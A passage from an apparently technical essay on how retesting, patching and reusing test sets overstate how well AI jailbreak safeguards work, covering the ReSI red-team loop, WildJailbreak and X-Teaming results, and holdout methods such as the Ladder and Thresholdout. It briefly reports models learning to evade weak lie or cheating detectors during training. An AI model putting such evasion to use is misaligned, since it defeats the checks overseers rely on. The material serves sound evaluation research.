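The factor for the earlier failures cancels, so a safeguard that passes on the thirtieth try is as likely to work as one that passes on the first. The team needs 5.6 tries on average.

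This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, even though the curse gets worse as the number of candidates grows, because the curse applies to scores taken at face value. A developer who assumed that passing a 90% accurate test makes a safeguard 90% likely to work would be badly overconfident. The correct answer is 50% because the calculation starts from the fact that only one idea in ten works. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of Bayesian adjustment in *The optimizer's curse*, and a correct prior already accounts for the curse.

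Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, quotes the statistician Philip Dawid on the principle that selection leaves a Bayesian estimate unchanged, and shows how much this depends on the prior. In a simulation with 100,000 true values, a standard procedure selected the 932 most striking measurements. Intervals based on the correct prior contained the true value for 95.3% of the 932. With a prior that treated all values as equally plausible, the intervals contained 95.1% of all the true values but only 65.4% of those selected.

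The principle doesn't excuse retesting until everyone passes. Yekutieli imagines students whose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each student's score is their ability plus noise of the same size, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. If an admitted student scored 1, the best estimate of their ability is 0.5. In a second version, every student ends up with a score above 0, as if they could resit until they passed. The best estimate for a student who scored 1 is then only 0.10.

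The professor's case is like building a new safeguard after each failure. A team that keeps testing the same safeguard on fresh prompts until it passes is in the second situation. With MacDermott's numbers, every safeguard would eventually pass, so knowing only that one had passed would leave the chance that it works at 10%. The report would have to include the failed runs for anyone to estimate that chance properly.

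### When ideas fail together

The cancellation above depends on each idea having an independent 10% chance of working. One reader of MacDermott's argument doubted this and expected either many ideas to work, because the problem is easy, or almost none, because it is hard. Safeguard ideas from a single team seem especially likely to succeed or fail together, since they protect the same model and often rely on the same beliefs about how attackers behave.

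Take two equally likely worlds. In one, half of the team's ideas work, and in the other none do. The test is as accurate as before, so a try passes half the time in the first world (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 10% of the time in the second. After a pass at the first try, the chance of being in the better world is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. In that world 90% of the safeguards that pass do work, which makes the overall chance 75%. Each failure before the pass makes the worse world more probable:

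| First pass comes at try | Chance that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 2% |

Across the two worlds, a quarter of all ideas work. If ideas succeeded independently at that rate, a pass on any try would mean a 75% chance that the idea works. Here, a pass on the first try still means 75%, but a pass after nine failures means about 2%. Someone who sees only the final result can't tell which of these happened.

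Language models that write code show a similar pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts. On the remaining, harder tasks, a pass was more likely to be false because the program had a bug the tests didn't catch. The researchers allowed up to 200 attempts, gave one point for a correct program and deducted up to eight for a false pass. For weaker models, the risk of a false pass soon outweighed the benefit of trying again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming tasks that models with lower accuracy on a single attempt tend to have more false passes.

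*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) treats the same problem in mathematics, where developers sample many answers from a model and train it on those that an automatic checker accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong depends on the model's ability at that problem and the checker's error rate. The number of attempts doesn't affect this chance, just as it doesn't affect MacDermott's 50%. But nobody knows the model's ability in advance, and a low pass rate is evidence that it is poor, so the researchers revise their estimate after seeing the results. The revision can be large. If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when the model is right half the time, but 83% when it is right once in 100 attempts.

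The same inference applies to a safeguard team, even though the team has one task of unknown difficulty and the programming and mathematics cases involve many tasks of different difficulty. This is a good reason to keep count of the versions that failed.

### Where selection stops being better

MacDermott concedes that selection can't do much if good ideas are very rare and the test is weak. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

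odds(works | pass) = odds(works) × P(pass | works) / P(pass | doesn't work)

In the original example, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by a ratio of 9 gives even odds. If 1% of ideas work and a working safeguard is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, the odds go from 1 to 99 up to 2 to 99, a chance of about 2%. MacDermott adds that several decent tests could be as informative as one very good one if they were independent. Two such tests with a ratio of 9 each would raise the chance in the original example from 10% to 90%. But two safeguard tests that draw on the same published jailbreaks are unlikely to be independent.

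A published reply to MacDermott objects that selection and training are not cleanly separate. Training on a test usually makes a pass less informative, but it may also raise the share of safeguards that work. The formula above includes both effects, and either could be larger. If training on the test raised that share from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the team would have a 60% chance of a working safeguard, compared with 50% from selection, but no test left to check whether it works.

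Selection is also more expensive, because most tries fail. In MacDermott's example 18% pass, so a developer that can afford two full training runs has only a 33% chance of getting a pass. The reply recommends using the failures to work out which ideas are bad and dropping them, which should work better than picking another idea at random. That is sensible, and MacDermott accepts that real developers already use earlier scores to choose their next ideas. But when developers do this, the proof that a pass keeps its value no longer applies directly. How much value the pass loses depends on how much they learn from the test, which adaptive data analysis can sometimes bound.

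*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that whether a developer has trained on a test is a matter of degree, which depends on how far the training and evaluation tests share the same blind spots. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) The post also collects experiments in which training against a detector of lies or cheating had very different results. Models tended to actually improve if the detector caught most of the bad behaviour, or if the training kept them close to their original state. With weak detectors, they tended to learn evasion.

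### Patching observed failures

Patching means repairing observed failures between test runs. It can act like selecting among safeguards or like training on an easily evaded test, depending on what the patch changes.

In the invented example at the start, 31 of 520 prompts produced harmful outputs, a failure rate of 6%. The simplest repair is a filter that blocks those 31 prompts word for word. The next run would show no failures, but fresh prompts of the same kinds would still produce harmful outputs about 6% of the time. This is the same problem as Bob's poster. A better repair uses the fact that 19 of the failures involved fictional framings. The team writes new fictional requests and trains the model to recognise the dangerous question inside the story, so that it also refuses such questions in stories nobody has tested.

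Let f be the failure rate before patching, and let g be the share of failures on fresh prompts that the patch also prevents. If the patch fixes every failure the team saw and causes no new ones, the old prompts show a failure rate of zero, while the true average failure rate on prompts of the same kind is about

f × (1 − g)

With f at 6%, that comes to 6% for the word-for-word filter (g = 0), 3% if half the benefit carries over, and 0.6% if nine-tenths does. The old prompts give a clean result in all three cases, so the team can only learn g from prompts that played no part in the repair.

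A patch is more likely to carry over beyond the test if it addresses the cause of a failure rather than its wording, and if the team adds its own examples to the ones it saw. Narrow rules added one failure at a time are the most worrying, since each removes a known failure from the test and may do little else. A team that abandons its whole approach after a failure and builds something different is closer to MacDermott's redrawing, but the new approach is still not a random draw, because the team chose it knowing what had gone wrong.

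### An automated loop: ReSI

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates a loop that combines patching with selection. Each round starts with automated attacks on the current model, built from harmful requests in a public collection called WildJailbreak. The attacks that succeed become training data. ReSI then tries several combinations of attack source and training method, and scores the resulting models on 128 WildJailbreak requests that it keeps out of training and holds fixed throughout the round. The two best combinations go on to full training, with up to three revisions per phase.

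To pass, a candidate must let through fewer attacks than the current model and score no more than three percentage points below the original model on following instructions and on answering harmless requests. The passing candidate with the largest safety gain becomes the target of the next round. The loop therefore combines training on failures with selection by score.

The researchers ran it on four models and tested the results on 2,000 other WildJailbreak requests. They also used X-Teaming, in which AI agents adapt their attack over several turns of conversation. ReSI's training data did not include this method. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded.

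| Model | WildJailbreak, before and after | Reduction | X-Teaming, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.05 → 0.45 | 96% | 80.50 → 16.98 | 79% |
| Ministral | 85.15 → 2.60 | 97% | 100.00 → 27.67 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 35.15 → 0.70 | 98% | 98.74 → 37.74 | 62% |
| Safin | 2.10 → 0.35 | 83% | 64.78 → 43.40 | 33% |

The patches did more than block the attacks ReSI had seen, since all four models also improved against X-Teaming. But the improvement only partly carried over, and a reader who saw just the WildJailbreak column would think these models much harder to break than they are. The gap between the columns doesn't measure overfitting, because X-Teaming was the harder test from the start. X-Teaming also counts a success if any of up to ten attack plans works, so the same improvement per attempt would show up as a smaller reduction.

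ReSI's selection step seems to have distorted the WildJailbreak figures only a little. In the search that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the Qwen model that ReSI selected had no failures on the 128-request panel. It failed on 0.45% of the 2,000 separate requests, and a model with that true failure rate would have no failures on 128 requests about 56% of the time.

The results on H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's written reasoning, are less trustworthy. When a model already fails on fewer than 5% of WildJailbreak requests, ReSI ranks candidates by their scores on 50 H-CoT requests instead. In the Qwen search, the version saved after 20 training steps failed on two of these requests (4%) and the one saved after 50 steps failed on four (8%). ReSI kept the earlier version, and the final results for Qwen also give 4% on H-CoT. The researchers acknowledge that the H-CoT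 requests used for selection overlap with the final test, and that the results are not independent evidence.

Even the X-Teaming test shares an AI judge with the training. GPT-4o determined which attacks had succeeded and could become training data, scored the candidates during selection, and graded the final models. It rates each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. An answer gets a 4 if it contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't fully give the user what they asked for. If GPT-4o consistently underrates some type of harmful answer, the training data will contain few examples of it, and the final scores will be too good on all the attack tests, including X-Teaming.

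## Adaptive reuse: how test feedback makes later scores less reliable

Both a team that patches failures and an automated loop like ReSI use the results of one test to build the next configuration. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman showed how misleading this can be, using only random numbers and a single round of feedback.

### Freedman's paradox

Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers. One column served as the outcome and the other 50 as possible explanations for it. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this setup with blood pressure as the outcome and how much people eat of various foods as the explanations. Freedman fitted a regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the other columns, and dropped the columns that seemed to contribute little. He then fitted a second regression to the same 100 rows, using only the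 columns he had kept.

In *Freedman's paradox*, Alexej (2017) repeated this 1,000 times, each time keeping the columns that were significant at the 25% level, about a dozen of the 50. The p-value of a regression is the chance of a fit at least this good if none of the columns were related to the outcome. It averaged 0.50 in the first regression, as expected for pure noise, and 0.011 in the second, low enough for many journals to accept the result as a discovery.

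The p-value in the second regression is wrong because its formula assumes that someone chose the dozen columns without looking at these rows, when they survived because they happened to match the outcome in these rows. Each match is weak, but the regression adds them together. Choosing columns this way also makes confidence intervals unreliable. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 explanatory columns, in which an automatic procedure decided which columns to keep. The 95% intervals for the columns it kept contained the true effect, zero, only 42% of the time.

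Picking only the best column would have been an ordinary case of the optimizer's curse. Freedman's procedure inflates the apparent fit more because it combines many lucky results into one.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turned this problem into a general model. Somebody holds a fixed sample of n cases from an unknown distribution. An analyst asks for the average of some quantity over the whole distribution, and the holder answers from the sample. The analyst can use every answer so far to choose the next question. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, writes this as

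f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

For a safeguard team, f_t is the configuration it tests at step t and R_t is the failure rate it receives. A is the rule for choosing the next configuration from past results, so it covers everything the team does between tests, including retraining and adjusting filters. A can be any rule, so guarantees proved in the model hold whether the team is careful, careless or even trying to cheat.

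In the model, the analyst sees only the answers, never the sample. A team that reads the transcripts of its failures learns far more.

### Two error rates

Suppose first that a team writes k configurations before it tests any of them. For a single configuration, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed failure rate misses the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k configurations, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving gives

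ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 100 configurations, 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, every score is within 6.4 percentage points of the truth. With 10,000 configurations, the margin is only 8.0 points. Theorists usually leave out the constants and say the error grows like √(log k / n), which is about 0.07 for k = 100 and n = 1,000.

In the worst adaptive case, the error grows like √(k/n), which is about 0.32 for the same numbers. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) explain this rate in *The Generic Holdout* with a version of Freedman's paradox. An analyst tests k quantities that have no real connection to an outcome. In a sample of n cases, each quantity still correlates with the outcome by chance, at about 1/√n, some positively and some negatively. The analyst reverses the sign of the negative ones and adds all k together. The chance correlations add up to k/√n, while the spread of the sum grows only by a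 factor of √k. Dividing the total by this factor gives a correlation of √(k/n).

The figures 0.07 and 0.32 show how fast each kind of error can grow, but both leave out constants, so they don't predict the gap in any particular case.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a clearer example, with numbers the reader can work out in full. It studies machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows how each submission scored on a hidden set of answers.

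A contestant who knows nothing about a hidden set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 lists of answers, flipping a coin for every answer. The contestant then keeps the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about half. For the final submission, the contestant gives each question the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The score of a random list varies around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points, and the lists that score above 50% average about 51.3%. Each kept list therefore has a 0.513 probability of being right on any one question. This is only slightly better than a coin flip, but a majority vote combines the small advantages of all the kept lists. With 50 kept lists, the majority is right about 57% of the time. The table compares this with resubmitting the best random list.

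| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

The middle column shows the effect of the optimizer's curse, which hardly changes as the number of attempts grows. The last column shows what the contestant gains by also using the scores to build a new submission. On questions outside the hidden set, both submissions would still be right half the time, because the scores contain no information about those questions.

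Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. The leaderboard score improved greatly as the number of submissions grew, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance. The contestant doesn't have to look at the questions or know which labels count. Kaggle, the company that ran many of these competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this gave no protection. Rounding interferes with the attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

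### Merging the changes that seemed to help

A safeguard team would not submit coin flips, but it follows the same steps if it keeps every change that improved the score and combines them into one version, which is a normal way to build software.

Suppose a safeguard fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and its true failure rate is also 5%. The team tries 20 small changes, one at a time. On average, each change fixes two failures and causes two new ones, so none of them really helps, but the exact numbers vary by chance. About eight will seem to help. If the team keeps only the best one, it will see about 46 failures instead of 50. If it merges all eight and they affect different prompts, it will see about 35. The team would then report a failure rate of 3.5% for a safeguard that still fails on 5% of new prompts.

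Retesting the merged version on the same 1,000 prompts would seem to confirm the improvement. In a real project, some of the changes do help, but only the gains from those changes would carry over to new prompts.

### How many questions a test set can answer

Dwork and colleagues (2014) also studied how many adaptive questions can be answered accurately from one sample. If the holder of the sample always gives the exact sample average, the limit is roughly proportional to the sample size, n. With about that many questions, an analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole sample and then ask a question on which the sample and the population differ widely. This takes very little adaptivity, since only the last question has to depend on earlier answers.

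Adding a little random noise to each answer raises the limit to about n². The noise barely affects an average over the whole sample, but it hides the quirks of individual cases that the analyst would otherwise exploit. In 2017, Hardt reported that the best known error for k questions, where k is at most n, was about k^(1/4)/√n. For 100 questions and 1,000 cases, this is 0.10, again ignoring constants, which is much closer to 0.07 than to 0.32.

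Computer scientists have also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive questions. An algorithm with unlimited computing time could answer a number that grows exponentially with n, but it would take too long to run on a realistic problem.

For a test set of 520 prompts, n² is about 270,000. Constant factors make the actual number of accurate answers much smaller. A human team that runs 40 tests is far below this theoretical limit, but an automated search could get closer.

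The number of batches matters more than the number of tests. Dwork and colleagues show that if a team tests its configurations in r batches, and uses the results only between batches, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to r but only with the logarithm of the number of configurations. Testing a hundred configurations in two batches therefore gives much more reliable scores than running a hundred tests in a row and making a change after each one.

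### Counting the possible histories

These results describe how errors grow, but a developer needs to know how many prompts to write. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple argument that leads to specific numbers.

Before any testing, the team could write down what it would build after every possible series of results. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", there are two possible second configurations, four possible third ones, and 2^b possible configurations after b results. The team will build only one of these, but all of them would be on a list written before testing began. The calculation for a fixed list therefore applies, with 2^b in place of k.

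The same holds for any kind of feedback that takes b bits to write down, where one bit is enough for a yes or a no. For a safeguard, the worrying error is a measured failure rate that is too low, so one side of Hoeffding's inequality is enough. The chance that the final score is too good by more than ε is then at most 2^b·exp(−2ε²n). To keep this chance below δ, the team needs

n ≥ ( b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2ε²

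A margin of 5 points at 95% confidence requires about 600 prompts, plus 139 for every bit of feedback. The table applies this formula to a team that gets 20 results from the same test set.

| What the team learns | Possible histories | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one configuration, tested once) | 1 | 600 |
| Up to 20 tries, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 1,200 |
| Pass or fail, 20 times | about a million | 3,400 |
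| Score to the nearest percentage point, 20 times | about 10⁴⁰ | 19,100 |
| Exact score, 20 times | about 10⁹³ | 43,300 |

The figure in the second row is so low because a team that stops at its first pass has received only "fail" results until then. It can follow only one path through the tests, so it can reach only 20 configurations. A team that keeps testing after a pass can follow many paths.

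A team that wants exact scores would do better to use new prompts for each test. Twenty separate sets of 1,200 prompts would give the same guarantee with 24,000 prompts in all. These sizes are sufficient but not always necessary. They are based on the worst possible use of each bit of feedback, so 20 exact scores on a smaller set may do little harm. Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the number of prompts needed when failures are rare.

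### Reading the failures

In the development loop, the team sees the score and also reads the transcript of every failure. A transcript of a few hundred words contains perhaps 2,000 bits, even after compression. Reading 31 of them gives the team about 62,000 bits, and according to the formula, the team would then need more than eight million prompts.

Writing more prompts doesn't help, because a larger test also produces more transcripts to read. If 5% of prompts lead to a failure, the team receives about 100 bits of information per prompt, whatever the test's size. The formula for a 5-point margin allows only one bit for every 139 prompts.

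A team that has read its failures could always build a filter that blocks those prompts word for word and does almost nothing else, so no guarantee of a small gap can cover every way a team might respond to the transcripts. Only fresh tests can show how often real developers come near that worst case.

Only the bits that influence the next configuration matter. Suppose someone outside the team reads the failures and can only choose one of eight repairs that the team prepared beforehand. The choice takes three bits, however long the transcripts were. Twenty such rounds take 60 bits, which requires about 8,900 prompts. This works only if that person tells the team nothing else.

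### Hearing only pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok's method, the Generic Holdout, gives researchers very limited feedback. A researcher divides the data into an exploration set, which anyone can study freely, and a holdout that nobody looks at. The researcher tests each promising idea on the holdout and learns only whether the result is "true" or "false", not how close it was. The researcher stops after a small number of ideas have passed.

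If a false idea has probability p of passing a single test, and the researcher tries at most s ideas and stops after k have passed, the probability of accepting any false idea is at most

s^k · p

Setting k = 1 gives the figure of 1,200 prompts. A team that continued testing until two configurations had passed would need about 1,800 prompts.

The team that was about to ship its fortieth configuration had seen no failures on 520 prompts. Suppose it had learned only that each of the first 39 configurations had at least one failure. By the same reasoning, it had 40 chances to get a clean result by luck, and setting 40·(1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate p, compared with 0.57% for a single test. In that case, the team could honestly have reported 1.3%. But it had read all the failures of the first 39, so the calculation doesn't apply.

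The Generic Holdout doesn't give a score when an idea passes. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping a second holdout for scoring and using it only on ideas that have already passed.

### The Ladder

Competitions need to publish scores, so Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a mechanism that reveals a new score only when it is a clear improvement. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a chosen step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, and the contestant learns only that the submission wasn't clearly better.

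This weakens the majority-vote attack because most random lists now produce no information. Each time a list does set a record, the next record is harder to reach by luck. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, even an attack adapted to the Ladder gained no more than one would expect from the best of the random lists.

The proof again counts possible histories. Their number is limited because the reported score changes only when it improves by a whole step, which can happen only so many times before it reaches the best possible value. Suppose a safeguard team is told its best failure rate so far in whole percentage points, with everything from 7% upward reported as "7% or more". After 20 tests there are about 890,000 possible histories, slightly fewer than with 20 pass-or-fail answers, so about 3,300 prompts are enough to keep the error within the same 5-point margin plus the size of one step. After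 40 tests the Ladder needs about 4,200 prompts, while 40 pass-or-fail answers need about 6,100.

Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions, the published best score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true value, whatever strategy the team uses. This bound is worse than the √(log k / n) for a fixed list, but it still depends on k only through its logarithm. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so the team gets no accurate score for versions that didn't improve on it. Hardt later found an attack that noticeably biases the Ladder, and developed a version with added noise that resists the attack and has a smaller worst-case error.

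The Ladder also relies on each contestant having only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a company whose groups each get their own results from the same hidden prompts and then share them. In ordinary use, the Ladder seems to do contestants little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo competition, only a few places in the top ten changed.

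### Thresholdout and differential privacy

Thresholdout, from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, gives the analyst a number every time. It relies on differential privacy, a mathematical definition that researchers originally developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

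P[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^γ · P[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

If γ is 0.05 and δ is zero, replacing one record changes the probability of any result by at most about 5%.

This privacy guarantee limits overfitting. If the records are test prompts, replacing one with a new prompt would barely change how likely the team was to get the same feedback and build the same configuration. The configuration therefore can't do much better on the old prompt than on the new one, whatever the team does with the feedback, as long as it has no other access to the prompts. The average difference between the test-set score and the score on new prompts is at most e^γ − 1 + δ, or about 5 points in this example. The guarantee weakens gradually and predictably as the team asks more questions, even if each question depends on earlier answers.

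Thresholdout uses an open training set and a hidden holdout set. For each question, it compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

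Questions on which the two sets agree therefore have almost no effect on the reliability of later answers, and the number an analyst can ask is exponential in n. Questions on which the training data have misled the analyst reduce that reliability more, and the sample can support somewhat fewer than n² of them.

To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues created 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They split the records evenly between a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that matched the label in both sets, and combined the 500 most promising into a classifier by a simple vote. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, but it was right only 50% of the time on fresh data. When the analyst had to use the holdout through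 Thresholdout, the overfitting to the holdout almost disappeared, and the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold of 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. For 20 questions, a 5-point margin and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires more than four million holdout records, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use. So Thresholdout has a proof for very large datasets and encouraging results on smaller ones, but no practical guarantee for a few thousand prompts.

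A threshold of 4 points can also hide safeguard failures. If a team has repaired every failure in its open set but the configuration still fails on 3.5% of hidden prompts, the reported failure rate would usually stay at zero. A developer who cares about rates near 1% would need a much smaller threshold, and therefore many more prompts.

### What limited feedback would cost a safeguard developer

All three mechanisms keep the hidden failures away from the people who would fix them. A developer can still learn from failures by dividing its prompts into an open set, whose failures the team reads and fixes as before, and a hidden set, which gives the team very little information. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) presents a system of this kind for machine-learning developers. Developers can study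 every error on the open set, but the system encrypts the hidden set so that only the people who label the data can read it. After each new version, the developers see one of five signals that show how much the open and hidden scores differ. By the formula above, 20 such signals would require about 7,000 hidden prompts.

The first drawback of hiding prompts is that the team can't learn from them. A developer that hides 1,200 of its 4,000 prompts has 30% fewer from which to learn what its safeguard gets wrong. But it can then test up to 20 configurations on the hidden prompts and stop at the first that passes. If passing requires zero failures on all 1,200, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the passing configuration's failure rate is below 0.5% on prompts of this kind.

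The second drawback is that the team learns little when a configuration fails. A safeguard that truly fails on only 0.1% of attempts would get through 1,200 prompts without a failure just 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, the team would see only "fail" and not know whether the cause was a rare accident or a whole type of attack missing from its open set. A separate pass or fail for each of eight types of attack would give the team a hint, but 20 such reports would take 160 bits, and the formula would then require about 22,800 prompts, nearly as many as 20 fresh sets would need.

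A developer may also have good reason to look at the hidden prompts. If an attack in the hidden set extracts dangerous instructions, it would be irresponsible to leave it unexamined just to keep the score reliable. The sensible response is to read the failure, fix it, move any hidden prompts that someone has read to the open set, and write new ones to replace them. The unread prompts have also influenced the repair, because the whole set determined which failures were found, so a strict guarantee requires replacing the entire hidden set. Hubis and colleagues' system likewise calls for a new test set when the old one can no longer support its guarantee.

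Most of the need for hidden prompts comes from frequent testing. A team needs about 900 hidden prompts for the 5-point margin if it works from the open set, runs the hidden test only at major milestones (say, at most five times), and stops at the first pass. If it instead reads the hidden failures after each of the five tests and starts again with new prompts, it needs about 4,600.

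## How much reused benchmarks have overfitted in practice

The guarantees in adaptive data analysis have to hold against any strategy, including deliberate cheating. Most researchers don't cheat, but critics of benchmarks warn that they may still overfit over time by building models that exploit quirks of the data, as Hardt (2025) summarizes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Some test sets have been in constant use for a decade or more, so researchers can check whether this has happened. Most of the checks found far less overfitting than the worst case allows. None of them involved safeguards, so applying their results to safeguard tests is an inference that depends on why they found little overfitting.

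### Kaggle competitions

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition and can keep adapting to them, but only the private scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, public scores that are consistently higher than private ones point to overfitting from reuse rather than distribution shift.

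For each of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the researchers averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions. Most averages were within 2 percentage points of zero and were positive about as often as negative, as expected from chance. Five competitions had larger gaps. In the one with the largest gap, the organisers had not split the data truly at random. The other four had very little test data. One of them had 90 public test cases, and another took its roughly 4,000 cases from only seven people.

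The researchers also looked separately at the top 10% of submissions, because averages could hide overfitting among the leaders, who have usually adapted the most. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the leaders' public scores were about 1 point too high, on accuracies near 55%. The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases, and even its leaders showed little sign of a gap. The worst-case rate there, √(k/n), is about 38 points ignoring constants, although no contestant saw the feedback on every submission. However, a more sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than chance would explain, especially among the leaders, so some mild overfitting may have occurred.

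This is less reassuring for safeguard tests, which are usually much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting from reuse, and AdvBench has 520. An error of 1 point also matters little at 55% accuracy, but it could make a safeguard that fails on 1% of attempts look perfect. Chance errors get smaller as failures get rarer, but on a small test they can still be large relative to the failure rate. With a failure rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 points on 10,000 prompts and 0.44 points on 520, nearly half the failure rate.

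### Rebuilt image tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. They then tested a wide range of old and new models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

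A drop like this could have several causes. Write A_old and A_new for a model's accuracy on the two test sets, and A_D and A_D′ for its accuracy on all the images that the old and new procedures could have produced. Then

A_old − A_new = (A_old − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_new)

The first bracket is the overfitting from reuse, the second is distribution shift, and the third is chance variation from drawing the new images. Chance can't explain the drops, because with 10,000 new images it moves an ImageNet score by only about 1 point.

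To test whether reuse or harder new images explained the drop in accuracy, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have lost the most if reuse had caused the drop, but they generally lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had done little harm.

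The comparison is good evidence that overfitting did not grow over the years, but it would not detect overfitting that affected every model equally. It also shows that a low failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, even though the researchers had tried to reproduce the original test as closely as they could.

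### Tuning on the test set

In the Kaggle and ImageNet studies, researchers inferred overfitting from what large communities had already done. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert deliberately produced it in an experiment, reported in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026). Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how quickly the model learns. The textbook advice is to choose them using a separate validation set and keep the test set for the final score.

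The experiment covered two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight types of model on each. In every run the researchers drew new training, validation and test sets from a common pool, picked 30 random combinations of settings, and trained a model with each. They then selected one winner by its validation score and another by its test score, and compared the two on the test set:

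gap = (test score of the test-set winner) − (test score of the validation winner)

With 30 runs for each type of model, this came to 36,000 trained models. If the validation and test sets are about the same size, the two winners should be equally good on average, so the gap estimates how much tuning on the test set inflates the score.

The inflation was real but small. On CIFAR-10, the average gap for each type of model was between 0.08 and 0.18 points. On MRPC, a much smaller benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was between 0.99 and 1.58 points. Repeating a run with new data and new random settings usually changed the score by more than these gaps. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs the gap was exactly zero, nearly always because the same model scored highest on both sets. The ranking of the model types stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other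 two, one adjacent pair swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues point out that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, because it doesn't use the results of earlier tries. Methods that use those results could overfit more. Fregonara and colleagues also measured one search at a time, whereas the effects of many groups' searches accumulate on a public benchmark. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a large reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, who found that overfitting during hyperparameter search was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than simple defaults.

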